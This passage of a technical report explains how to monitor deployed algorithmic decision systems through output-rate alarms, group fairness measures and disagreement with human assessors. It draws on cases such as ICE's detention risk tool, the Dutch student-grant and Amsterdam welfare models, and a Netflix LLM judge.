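In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that advises Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers whether to detain a person during deportation proceedings. It scores the risk that the person will abscond or endanger the public, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The department intended the tool to reduce detention. Counsel Stack's *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a court opinion, lists the tool's four original outputs: release, release on bond, referral of the decision to a supervisor, and detention without bond.

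*Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that ICE later dropped two of the four recommendations, removing bond in 2015 and suspending release for everyone in 2017. By 2019, ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their level of risk. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* quotes a statement confirming that the release option had gone but, contrary to Koulish and Evans, maintaining that the tool could still recommend bond.

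Anyone with monthly counts of the four outputs could have noticed a recommendation fall to zero, but the counts were hard to get. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes how the two researchers and their colleagues requested the tool's rules and results in 2014. The department first replied that it had no records describing the algorithm. The researchers sued, reached a settlement in January 2017 and eventually received summary data on 1.4 million assessments. They also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and the later changes, but received none. They could compare the tool's outputs over time, but had no validated release rate to compare them with.

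The records also showed that ICE had made subtler changes to the scores for some offences and the thresholds between risk levels, partly to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool. As a result, some people whom the tool would once have rated a low danger were now rated medium. If an operator makes a system imitate its users, a falling override rate can look like an improvement even as the system moves away from its documented purpose.

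Outsiders also obtained data on the final decisions. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested records about the altered tool in July 2018, and a class action followed in 2020. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* quotes the suit's main figures, which cover people the government had rated low risk. About 47% of them were granted release between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% between then and September 2019. The complaint, published by NYCLU (2020), alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted a "No-Release Policy" at about the time the tool changed, so the figures do not isolate the tool's effect.

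Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the 2017 change to estimate how removing the tool's release recommendation affected releases. The removal cut releases by about half, from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. Hausman also found that officers had already been overriding release recommendations well over half the time, while almost never overriding recommendations to detain, which partly explains why the effect was not larger. Monitoring only the final decisions would have shown releases falling by half, even though the tool had stopped recommending release completely.

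The figures helped bring about a court order but not a lasting change. In 2020, the court told ICE to return to individual decisions (UCLA Law COVID Behind Bars Data Project, *Velesaca v. Decker*). Five years later, lawyers in the case reported that ICE's New York office had detained 99.8% of people between January 2024 and February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025).

### A rise that the operator had planned

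Alert rates can also rise sharply for a harmless reason, such as a deliberate change to the system. Duke Health, a hospital and clinic network in North Carolina, has an alert that reminds staff to ask patients how they prefer to learn about their care. Staff often ignored it, so in February 2020 Duke added a yellow banner that stayed on the screen until they had dealt with it. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* (Douthit, Musser and colleagues, 2020) compared the 19 weeks before the redesign with the 19 weeks after it. The average number of alerts rose from 12,872 to 42,527 a week.

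The number of patients with an alert fell by 18% over the same period, but alerts per patient rose from 1.1 to 4.9. The researchers suspect that the software often counted a new alert when staff moved between screens. If Duke had counted each patient once, it would have seen a fall instead of a threefold rise. The benefits agency should likewise count each referred application once, however often the referral appears on a caseworker's screen.

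Any control chart of the weekly count would have given an alarm, and anyone checking the redesign plan would have found the cause in minutes. The change may still have done harm, because the share of required assessments that staff completed fell from 58% to 40%. The pandemic began to disrupt clinics shortly after the redesign, so the researchers could not tell how much of the fall the banner caused.

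### What to expect from an alarm

These cases support using rate alarms to detect large, sudden changes, including an output that stops. Users tend to complain about sudden increases anyway, so the main benefit of an alarm in those cases is often a faster response. Alarms are most useful when outputs become rarer. Caseworkers at the benefits agency would soon object to the extra work if referrals rose from 240 to 480 a month, but they might welcome the lighter workload if referrals fell to 120. The agency would then need the chart to notice the problem.

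Slow changes are much easier to miss, as with the amiodarone alert, and a system that has always performed badly may never trigger an alarm. In the eight weeks before the pandemic, the sepsis model's daily alert rate stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, which would have looked reassuring on a chart. But University of Michigan researchers found the model's accuracy "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed, according to MedCity News (2021). They needed to know which patients had developed sepsis to measure its accuracy.

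None of these studies can show what share of all faults a rate alarm would catch. Wright et al. and Kassakian et al. found most of their faults by looking for unusual counts, and Ray et al. tested their methods on faults already known. The agency's data-feed fault left the number of referrals unchanged, so a fault like it would have entered these samples only if someone had noticed it another way.

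## Finding outputs that disadvantage a group

A steady recommendation rate can hide a change in who receives the recommendations. Suppose that 1,600 of the benefits agency's 2,000 monthly applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B. At first, the system refers 12% of each group, or 192 people from A and 48 from B. A year later, it refers 11% of group A and 16% of group B, or 176 and 64 people. The total is still 240, so a chart of the overall rate would not show the change.

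### Measuring the gap

An analyst can compare two groups' referral rates, p(A) and p(B), by taking their difference or their ratio. The ratio depends on whether the analyst counts the people the system refers (the adverse output) or those it does not refer (the favourable output).

| Measure | Formula | Value | 95% confidence interval | Value with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | p(B) − p(A) | 5 points | 1.1 to 8.9 points | 0 |
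| Ratio of favourable outputs | (1 − p(B)) / (1 − p(A)) | 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 |
| Ratio of adverse outputs | p(B) / p(A) | 1.45 | 1.12 to 1.89 | 1 |

The interval for the rate difference is

p(B) − p(A) ± 1.96 × √(p(A) × (1 − p(A)) / n(A) + p(B) × (1 − p(B)) / n(B))

where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of applicants. All three intervals exclude the value for no gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. About 85% of the variance comes from group B, because it is so much smaller. Collecting more data on group A would hardly narrow the interval.

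The rate difference is the easiest measure to convert into a number of people. At group A's rate, the system would have referred 44 people from group B instead of 64, so the gap amounts to 20 extra referrals a month for group B.

A control chart of the rate difference would have limits about 5.4 points either side of zero, so one month with this 5-point gap would not trigger an alarm. If the gap persisted, a CUSUM chart with the usual settings would trigger one in the third month. Both charts assume that the documented gap is zero. If the provider had documented a gap of 4 points, a gap of 5 would be poor evidence of drift, although it might still be unjustified.

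### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for such gaps is the four-fifths rule from American hiring. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a hiring test as having an adverse impact if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. Smaller gaps can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant.

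In the agency's case, the favourable ratio of 0.94 passes easily, even though the system refers group B 1.45 times as often as group A. The system could refer 28% of group B, more than two and a half times group A's rate, and still pass. When the adverse output is rarer, even larger relative gaps can pass. If the system referred only 1% of group A, for example, it could refer 20% of group B. Applying the 80% threshold to referral rates instead gives 11 / 16 = 0.69, which clearly fails.

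The threshold also ignores sample size. Suppose a small office has ten applicants from group B a month, and the true referral rate is 12% for everyone. Three referrals among the ten would fail the rule (0.70 / 0.88 = 0.795), and chance alone produces three or more about one month in nine.

The rule's legal standing has weakened too. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. At the end of July, the government's personnel office removed references to them from federal personnel regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and National Law Review projected final action in November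 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that even if the guidelines disappear, employers can remain liable for disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately affects a protected group.

The four-fifths rule is meant for hiring, so for the benefits agency it is only a convention. The agency would do better to report the rate difference and the adverse ratio with their uncertainty intervals.

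### Unequal rates and unequal errors

A gap in referral rates may mean that one group's applications contain more errors, or that the system makes more mistakes about that group. Before the change, 10% of applications in each group contained a serious error. The table gives two explanations for the later figures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **If group B now has more errors** | | |
| Applications with an error | 137 | 63 |
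| Correct referrals | 103 | 47 |
| Wrong referrals | 73 | 17 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 59% | 73% |
| Share of sound applications referred | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **If the system makes more mistakes about group B** | | |
| Applications with an error | 160 | 40 |
| Correct referrals | 120 | 30 |
| Wrong referrals | 56 | 34 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 68% | 47% |
| Share of sound applications referred | 3.9% | 9.4% |

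In both cases, 150 of the agency's 240 referrals are correct, the same 62.5% as at validation. The agency could not tell from the overall rate or the overall share of correct referrals that sound applicants in group B had become more than twice as likely as those in group A to face a check.

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch report from Eindhoven University of Technology, defines the false positive rate as false positives divided by all actual negatives. Here, that is the share of error-free applications that the system refers. The false negative rate is the share of applications with an error that it fails to refer. Equalised odds, a common fairness standard, requires both rates to be the same across groups, while equal opportunity requires only the false negative rate to be the same.

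The agency can't calculate the false positive rate exactly, because it doesn't know which of the unreferred applications are sound. But most of them are, so it can estimate the rate by dividing the wrong referrals by all applications without a confirmed error. For group B in the second half of the table, that gives 34 / 370 = 9.2%, close to the true 9.4%. Estimating the false negative rate still requires random checks.

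These measures can disagree about the same system. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the first version of Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

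On the first three measures non-Dutch applicants came off worse, and on the last one Dutch applicants did. The reason is that the share of applications that deserved investigation also differed. It works out at about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. For any group,

false positive rate = t × q / (1 − q) × (1 − s) / s

where q is the share of cases that deserve a flag, t is the share of those that the system flags, and s is the share of flags that are correct. If q differs between two groups, the false positive rate, t and s cannot all be equal unless the system makes no false positives at all (or finds nothing).

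A model that becomes more accurate for both groups can shrink several gaps between them at once, even if it cannot close them all. The formula does not imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

Choosing a measure is "a policy choice", as *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* puts it. Amsterdam chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical for the benefits agency, which can calculate it from its ordinary records of completed checks.

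### When the gap reflects real need

If group B's applications contain more errors, the documented purpose may require referring more of them. But the evidence that they contain more errors often comes from the same checks that the system triggers.

Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk score to help find students who wrongly claimed the grant for living away from their parents. The score followed simple rules based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Employees worked through lists of students in order of score and chose whom to check, sometimes with a home visit. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) measured what happened to students with a non-European migration background at each step, mainly in a population of 248,650 grant recipients in 2014. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

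- 2.0 times as likely to get a high risk score
- 6.2 times as likely to be picked by an employee for a home visit
- 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse.

An operator who monitored only the score would have seen the gap of 2.0 and missed the larger one that followed. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The employees' instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student housing from home visits.

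Together, the last two ratios suggest that visits to these students were only about half as likely to be fruitless. The process might have passed the test that DWP used for its advances model, which compares how often referrals prove correct. Algorithm Audit attributed much of the misuse found in this group to excessive checking, since DUO rarely looked for misuse among other students. It could not establish whether misuse was more common in the group, because it could not separate a real difference from the bias in the process, and DUO's random sample was too small.

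The benefits agency would likely have the same problem with sample size. If 15.8% of group B's applications and 8.6% of group A's contained an error, checking 100 random applications from each group would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in three.

A real difference in need does not settle whether a disparity is legal. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that, under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. They re-audited the DUO score and compared how often each group was labelled high-risk, rather than error rates, because the legal inquiry starts from the adverse effect on the group. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million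 for compensation.

### How adjustment can hide discrimination

An analyst who finds a gap will usually look for something that explains it. Suppose group B has come to include more self-employed people and group A fewer, and that the system still refers 30% of self-employed applicants and 10% of everyone else:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
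| Other | 152 of 1,520 (10%) | 28 of 280 (10%) |
| Total | 176 of 1,600 (11%) | 64 of 400 (16%) |

The gap disappears once the analyst adjusts for self-employment, for instance by standardisation. That would be reassuring if self-employed applicants made more errors. But suppose caseworkers find an error in only 20 of the 60 self-employed people referred, compared with 130 of the other 180. The adjusted figure would then hide that the system is relying on irregular income, which is a poor warning sign, and that most of the people this disadvantages are in group B.

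The DUO score is an extreme case. It depended on only three characteristics, so any two students who matched on all three got the same score. An analyst who adjusted for all three would have found no gap, whatever the scoring rules were.

Holstege and colleagues cite a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that shows how a neutral characteristic can stand in for a protected one. The court found that pension rules that treated part-time workers differently indirectly discriminated against women, who made up over 80% of part-time workers in Spain. Comparing only men and women who worked the same hours would have hidden the disadvantage.

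As with case mix, the agency should adjust only for characteristics that really predict errors, and it can use random or blind checks to test whether they do. It should also report the unadjusted gap.

### Small and overlapping groups

In a subgroup with 40 applicants a month, the standard error of the monthly referral rate is about 5 percentage points, so a rise from 12% to 16% would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Pooling a year of applications cuts the standard error to 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect the rise if it lasted all year. But if the rise began in October, the annual rate would be only 13%. A CUSUM updated after each case, as suggested for the small office, avoids fixed periods.

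A gap can also exist only where two groups overlap. In this example, the referral rate is 12% for each group and for each sex:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 112 of 800 (14%) | 12% |
| Group B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 12% |
| Total | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Yet the system refers women in group B five times as often as men in group B. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, warned the city about this kind of gap. He argued that reducing bias against people with a migration background overall would not protect women with a migration background, or those living in certain postcodes.

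An agency cannot check every combination of characteristics. Five characteristics with two values each produce 32 subgroups. If the agency tested each at the 5% level, one or two would look unusual by chance, so it would need a stricter threshold. It makes sense to choose a few combinations in advance, based on who is most likely to be harmed and on past complaints. Amsterdam's bias analysis did not cover parents, and Lighthouse Reports later found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them.

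### When the agency does not know who is in which group

Many operators have no record of their applicants' ethnicity, religion or health, because EU data protection law restricts the collection of these "special categories" of data. Age and gender are generally not special categories, so operators can usually start by comparing outputs across age and gender groups.

DUO avoided handling individual data on ethnicity by using totals from Statistics Netherlands, which already held information on country of birth. The totals counted students at each step of the process and covered more than 300,000 people. Statistics Netherlands rounded the figures to the nearest ten and released none for groups of ten or fewer. Such totals work well for a periodic audit, but a monthly chart would need a standing arrangement with the statistics office.

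Holstege and colleagues tested a method that requires no group data. It starts with all cases in one cluster. At each step, it splits the cluster in which the chosen measure, such as a high-risk label, varies most into two, based on the applicants' characteristics. The researchers then check on separate data whether the most unusual cluster differs from the rest, correcting for testing several clusters. In the DUO data, students in the cluster with the most high-risk labels were more often in vocational education, lived near their parents and were aged 15–18 or 25–50. This was consistent with the official totals for students with a non-European background.

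Those three characteristics were the score's only inputs, so the method had largely recovered DUO's own rules. Someone still had to recognise which protected group the cluster resembled, and the researchers had the official totals to confirm it. They present the tool as a starting point for human experts.

Testing is also harder for outside investigators because an operator cannot simply give them personal records. Amsterdam ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and returned only totals for eight demographic splits. This protected applicants' privacy, but the investigators had to trust the city's results, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier ones.

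### What Article 4a permits

Since late July 2026, EU law has also allowed deployers to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The AI Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, partly because a deployer's own actions can cause bias. For instance, the agency might cause bias by lowering the cut-off.

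The processing must be strictly necessary, and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The operator must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation.
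- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality, and the operator documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access it.
- The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The operator's processing records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

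The first condition may be the hardest for the benefits agency to meet. If the agency can answer the question using totals from the statistics office, it will struggle to argue that it needs individual records. It would have a better case if the totals arrived too late or could not be linked to the results of checks.

Under the ban on sharing, the agency could not send the records to its provider, and an outside auditor would probably have to work from totals, as Lighthouse Reports did. Deletion complicates long-term monitoring because the agency may want to repeat the comparison next year. It could keep each group's monthly counts if they were large enough that nobody could identify an individual.

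Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias, nor does it require applicants to disclose their ethnicity. An agency that has never asked for it would still have to obtain that data.

### Smart Check in testing and in use

Amsterdam did much of what this section recommends, but the live results still surprised the city. It first ran its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications to see which deserved investigation, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

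Amsterdam also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, notes that operators rarely do this before deployment. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals and men.

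To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap between these groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants.

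In the 2023 pilot, the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its bias reversed. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The low cut-off may explain the extra flags, but Lighthouse Reports considers the new bias harder to explain.

Part of the gap could have been chance. Neither account gives a confidence interval. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. With twice as many wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be borderline significant. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. He said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which is a fair assessment given how short the pilot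 was.

Comparing the model with caseworkers during the pilot would have helped, but accounts differ on whether this was possible. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

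The Municipality of Amsterdam last edited its public register entry in September 2025, almost two years after shelving the system. The entry still contains the pre-pilot finding that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, so it would mislead anyone using the register to check the city.

### Fairness drift over ten years

Smart Check's bias changed between testing and live use. Gaps between groups can also open gradually in a system that started out fair. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift and defines it as performance that drifts differently across groups.

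The most detailed study so far is by Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals to build models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on data from 2013 and measured their performance by race and by sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its predictions for patients as a whole became too inaccurate.

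The original pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more steeply for Black patients. Its specificity (one minus the false positive rate) followed the same pattern, so Black patients faced a growing excess of false warnings. Recalibration improved the model for both groups without closing the gap.

The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models. Recalibration brought the gap almost back to its starting level for readmission, reduced the widening for death and made no difference for pneumonia. Men accounted for 91% of operations, so a model adjusted to fit patients as a whole will mostly fit men.

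A gap can also narrow because the model gets worse for the group it had served better. The pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men but stayed about as reliable for women. A chart of the gap alone would make this look like progress, so the agency should also plot each group's figures.

Davis and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level than usual. No clinician acted on the predictions. Even with a large dataset, they could not analyze smaller groups. Native American patients had about 290 operations a quarter, or around three deaths at the average death rate, which is too few to tell whether the model was missing more of them.

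Each new version of the system gives the benefits agency a reason to compare the groups again, even if the provider reports better overall accuracy. The reference set can help, but 500 randomly chosen applications would include only about 100 from group B. That is too few to catch a rare change reliably, so the agency should add more from that group.

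## Measuring disagreement with human assessors

The data-feed fault described earlier left the benefits agency's referral rate at 12%, and it could have left each group's rate unchanged too. The agency could still find such a fault by comparing the system's outputs with human assessors' judgments of the same cases. The Royal College of Radiologists advises UK hospital departments to track how often AI and staff disagree, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing AI results with radiologists' reports by hand was fairly common. Ten of the participants did not monitor their AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage.

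### Three kinds of disagreement

The agency can measure disagreement before or after caseworkers see the output, or when an applicant appeals. Suppose caseworkers refuse or reduce payment in 100 cases a month, ten of those applicants appeal, and four win.

| Measure | In one month | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a blind assessment | 180 of 2,000 applications (9%) | How far independent human judgment differs from the system, in both directions | Whether caseworkers follow the system in practice |
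| Overrides | 48 of 240 referrals (20%) | How often caseworkers reject a referral they have seen | Bad referrals that they accept, and errors the system did not flag |
| Reversals on appeal | 4 of 100 refusals or reductions (4%) | Final decisions that did not survive a challenge | Wrong decisions that nobody challenged |

The percentages have different denominators, so the agency should not compare them directly.

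Overrides are the easiest to collect, because the agency's logs already contain them, but they depend on the caseworkers as well as on the system. Suppose caseworkers judging blind would disagree with 90 of the 240 referrals. In ordinary work they override only 48, so seeing the referral seems to change their minds in 42 of the 90 cases, or 47%. Researchers call this the switch rate. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue that agreement and switch rates are not enough to judge an AI system's effect, since a change of mind can make a decision better or worse. They analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 practitioners in four medical studies. Human and AI decisions matched up to 81% of the time, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely.

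The agency could measure the switch rate directly by having caseworkers record a judgment, look at the system's output and then decide. However, people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. Campagner and colleagues found that this effect, which they call self-anchoring, was strong among clinicians reading MRI scans. The measured switch rate may therefore understate the system's influence in ordinary work.

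Appeals reveal the least about the system. An appeal tests the caseworker's final decision, sometimes with new evidence, and the referral may have had little influence on that decision. The result can take months. The number of appeals also depends on who is willing and able to appeal. If a local charity starts helping applicants to appeal, reversals could double even if neither the system nor the caseworkers have changed. And an applicant who received too much money because the system missed an error has no reason to appeal.

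### Drawing a blind sample

During a silent run, every application gets a blind assessment. After launch, the agency has to choose a sample, which must include applications that the system did not refer. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* similarly suggests that when software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that the software classified as normal.

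A simple random sample of 300 applications would contain only about 36 referrals. The agency can get more from the same effort by sampling one in three of the referred applications (80) and one in eight of the others (220). Suppose the assessors disagree with 30 of the 80 referrals, and would have referred 11 of the other 220 applications. The estimates for the whole month are

referred by the system only: 30 × 3 = 90

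referred by the assessor only: 11 × 8 = 88

The estimated disagreement is 178 out of 2,000, or 8.9%. The unweighted figure of 41 out of 300, or 13.7%, is too high because the sample deliberately contains extra referrals. The estimate of 88 disagreements among unflagged applications is imprecise, and the true number could easily be anywhere from 40 to 140, but the agency could not estimate it at all without the 220 unflagged applications in the sample.

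To keep the assessment blind and fair, the agency should:

1. Let software pick the cases at random, so that nobody can leave out awkward ones.
2. Remove the output and score, along with indirect clues such as a place in the queue for checks.
3. Show assessors only what was on file when the system ran, because the result of a later check would give the answer away.
4. Mix the referred and unreferred applications in random order.
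5. Ask the question that the documentation implies, which here is whether a caseworker could work out the right payment from the application.
6. Store each judgment, with the time, before anyone reveals the output.
7. Give some of the applications to two or three assessors, who work separately.

The measured rate of disagreement can depend more on how a match is defined than on the system. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* counted the software and the radiologists' reports as agreeing only if they matched on the presence, number, size and location of nodules (small spots in the lung). By this rule they disagreed on 84% of 650 scans. In 32% of all the scans, the differences involved only findings that did not call for action, so a rule that ignored those differences would have cut the figure to 52%.

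### Agreement, kappa and direction

Suppose caseworkers do blind assessments of all 2,000 applications in three separate months: one at baseline, one after the system started referring more people, and one with the data-feed fault.

| | Baseline | System refers more | Data-feed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refer | 150 | 160 | 50 |
| Only the system refers | 90 | 200 | 190 |
| Only the assessor refers | 90 | 80 | 190 |
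| Neither refers | 1,670 | 1,560 | 1,570 |
| Agreement | 91% | 86% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| McNemar's statistic | 0 | 51 | 0 |

Agreement is the share of applications on which the system and the assessor give the same answer. It falls only from 91% to 86% when the system's referrals rise by half, because most applications are ones that neither would refer. A system that never referred an application would agree with these assessors 88% of the time.

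In *Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment*, Maehara (2025) compared software that looks for blood clots in the lungs with radiologists' reports on 23,319 CT scans. They agreed on 98.8% of scans, but only half of the software's flags were correct on scans done for reasons other than a suspected clot. The software flagged 1.6% of all scans, and the published figures imply that software that never flagged anything would have agreed with at least 97.7% of the reports. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, describes another study of clot-detection software, covering more than 32,000 scans. Agreement was 97.8%, but the software missed 15% of confirmed cases.

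Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the system and the assessor each referred 12% of applications at random. At baseline, pₑ = 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789, so κ = (0.91 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

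A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the system and the assessor each refer 75% of applications with a serious error and 5% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows what happens when only the share of applications with a serious error changes.

| Applications with an error | Referral rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.4% | 90% | 0.16 |
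| 10% | 12% | 88% | 0.42 |
| 15% | 15.5% | 86% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 40% | 77% | 0.51 |

The confusing new form raised the share with an error from 10% to 15%, so it would lower agreement and raise kappa even though neither the system nor the assessors had changed. Kappa at 10% is below the agency's 0.57 because the agency's assessors and system tend to react to some of the same clues. The agency should compare kappa only between periods with similar referral rates, and should always report the four counts used to calculate it.

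McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements lean one way. It uses only the applications on which the system and the assessor differ:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number that only the system refers and c is the number that only the assessor refers. When the system refers more, this gives (200 − 80)² / 280 = 51. As with the PSI test, chance alone would rarely produce a value above 9.

McNemar's test cannot detect a fault that adds disagreements equally in both directions. In the data-feed column, its statistic is 0, but kappa falls from 0.57 to 0.10. The agency therefore needs to track the number of disagreements as well as their direction.

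The test also needs adjusting in two situations. The first is when a system is meant to lean one way. For example, reviewers are expected to confirm only 10% of the flags from Stanford's infection tool. Operators of such systems should test against the expected split. The second is when the sample contains extra referrals, which makes the raw counts misleading. In the sample of 300, raw counts of 30 and 11 would give a test statistic of 8.8, close to the alarm threshold, although the scaled-up counts of 90 and 88 are nearly equal. The agency should divide the difference between the scaled-up counts by its standard error, which is about 29 applications. After the rise in referrals, the same sampling rates would give a difference of about 120, or four standard errors, so a sample is enough to detect a change of this size.

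### How often people disagree with each other

No system can agree with every assessor if the assessors disagree among themselves. Suppose two caseworkers judge the same applications blind and give different answers on 7% of them. If they make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong on about 3.6%. A perfect system would disagree with each caseworker on about 3.6% of applications, and a system as good as the caseworkers would disagree with each on 7%. The baseline disagreement of 9% is slightly worse than the human level of 7%, and the 14% after the rise in referrals is twice that level.

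Netflix uses human disagreement to set an alarm. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a language model that checks the short texts telling viewers why Netflix recommends a title. The model, called a judge, approves each text, sends it back for revision or finally drops it. Each week the company draws about 300 texts, in fixed proportions from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that the judge dropped. At least three people rate each text, and the majority verdict counts as correct. For each measure of performance M, such as the share of bad texts that the judge rejects, the rule is

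M(judge) ≥ mean of M(raters) − 2 × standard deviation of M(raters)

If three raters score 96%, 93% and 90% against the majority, their mean is 93% and the standard deviation is 3 points, so the judge has to reach 87%, two standard deviations below the mean. This threshold is meant to drop when people also find the task harder, whereas a fixed one would penalise the judge in a week when the texts were hard for everyone. During a five-week test on the Netflix mobile app, the judge stayed within the limits on every measure, so the alarm has not yet been shown to detect real drift.

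Because the rule uses only three raters, one careless person can lower the standard a great deal. If the third rater had scored 78% instead of 90%, the judge would have needed only about 70%. The comparison also favours the raters, because each one's vote counts towards the majority. If the judge and three raters were each right 90% of the time, independently, each rater would match the majority 91% of the time and the judge only 88%. The agency can avoid this bias by comparing how often the system agrees with each caseworker to how often caseworkers agree with each other.

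### When disagreement is persistent

One bad month may be chance, and one strict caseworker may account for most of the disagreements. The agency can call disagreement persistent if it meets four conditions:

- It goes in the same direction, such as the system referring applications that assessors would not.
- It lasts for several periods, for example three months in a row.
- It appears with several assessors.
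- It concentrates in the same type of case.

To apply the second condition, the agency would do better to assess 100 applications every month than 300 once a quarter. Three months in the same direction occur by chance about one time in four, so the agency should also test the three months' combined counts. A very large disagreement, such as the one caused by the data-feed fault, needs attention at once.

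Some published definitions cover only time. According to a summary published by Aidoc, the software's vendor, *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring of FDA-approved artificial intelligence* defines drift as a discrepancy rate above its 95% confidence interval for seven consecutive days. The study covered 11,999 scans for lung clots over about 15 months and found a discrepancy in 3.1% of them. That averages less than one discrepancy a day, so this kind of rule works best on a rolling average. With separate daily rates, a single day without a discrepancy would restart the seven-day count.

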